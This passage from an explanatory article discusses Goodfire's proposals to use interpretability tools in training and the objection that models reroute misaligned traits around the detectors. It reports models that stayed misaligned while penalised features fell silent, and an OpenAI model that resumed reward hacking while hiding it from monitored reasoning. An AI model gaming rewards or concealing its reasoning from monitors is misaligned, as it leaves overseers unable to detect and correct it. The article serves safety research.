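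Together, these tests are good evidence that the model came to express misalignment through other features at or before layer 20. They are also the clearest support for the rerouting objection, because the blocked features stayed low while the behaviour returned. However, the experiment used a penalty on activations, so it doesn't prove that projecting the gradient would fail in the same way.

One response is to add each new set of features to the penalty. Each round then requires someone to notice that the model has become misaligned and to repeat the search. Larger sets also tended to reduce performance on the training task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training.

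### Whether a tool used in training still works as a test

Rerouting can also make finished models harder to check. Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability to find dangerous traits that don't show up in a finished model's answers. If training uses the same tools, a model may pass the check because the trait has moved to a place the tools don't cover.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training against such a detector "the most forbidden technique". In the interview with Goodfire, The Cognitive Revolution's host described an OpenAI experiment that illustrates the danger. OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to reward hack. Reward hacking declined at first, then returned, but the reasoning no longer revealed it.

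When a detector flags a bad thought and training penalises it, the model can learn to have the thought undetected. After McGrath published his essay, readers argued over whether Goodfire's proposal, which splits the gradient into components and applies only the acceptable ones, carries the same risk. One reader replied that the proposal would help only if people could identify and correctly interpret every component. Otherwise, the reader argued, the pressure to learn the trait would move into the components they didn't understand.

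If two solutions fit the data equally well and only one triggers a detector, a penalty gives the undetected one a lower loss. Projection leaves their losses equal, so the loss doesn't favor hiding the trait. But projection can still make the detected solution harder to reach. If the model then learns the trait elsewhere, someone who relies on the detector will miss it, just as they could with a penalty.

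In *BLOCK-EM*, for example, someone monitoring only the 20 penalised features would have seen almost no warning in a model that was misaligned in about a third of its answers. A new search with the same autoencoder still found other relevant features. But that search started from a model already known to be misaligned and used judged answers to select the features, so it doesn't show that the autoencoder would have revealed the trait to someone who had no other reason to suspect it.

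Goodfire's main practical reply is a method for reducing hallucinations. The model being trained writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the original model reads it. A probe on the copy's activations estimates which claims are made up, and reinforcement learning uses that estimate to compute the reward.

Freezing the copy removes the easiest way to evade the probe. If training backpropagated through a probe on the model itself, the gradient would push the activations directly towards a lower probe reading, which could happen without any change in behaviour. With a frozen copy, changes to the trained model's activations affect the reward only if they change the text. To evade the probe, the model would have to learn to write false claims that the copy doesn't recognise as false, with only a score as feedback.

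According to Goodfire, this method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's activations. In the interview, McGrath said that the team had checked the results against a separate model with web search, and that the trained model hadn't simply made fewer claims. When the team trained too hard, the model's answers became incoherent before the probe failed. McGrath also agreed that much of the improvement came from correcting the model while it wrote, which doesn't depend on the training.

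These results are encouraging for using probes as a source of reward. They don't settle the dispute about choosing gradient components, because that method has to measure features in the model as it trains, and a frozen copy can't supply that model's gradients.

McGrath also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while testing would use slower and more thorough ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations. He acknowledges that this is still hypothetical. Two tools that rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts could fail together, so using both might provide less independent evidence than it seems.

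People also disagree about whether companies should develop these methods. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that safety researchers have long studied such methods and should find out whether they help, without assuming that developers should use them on the most capable models. A critic replying to the post objected less to the research than to the prospect of Goodfire selling the methods to frontier AI companies, since those companies need interpretability as an independent test.

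Goodfire's position on using these techniques now is closer to its critics' than the dispute suggests. McGrath said in the interview that nobody should yet use them to train a frontier model. He would first want evidence from auditing exercises that investigators could still find hidden problems at least as well as before. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, advised against using the techniques to make a model less deceptive and said that this might never be a suitable use.
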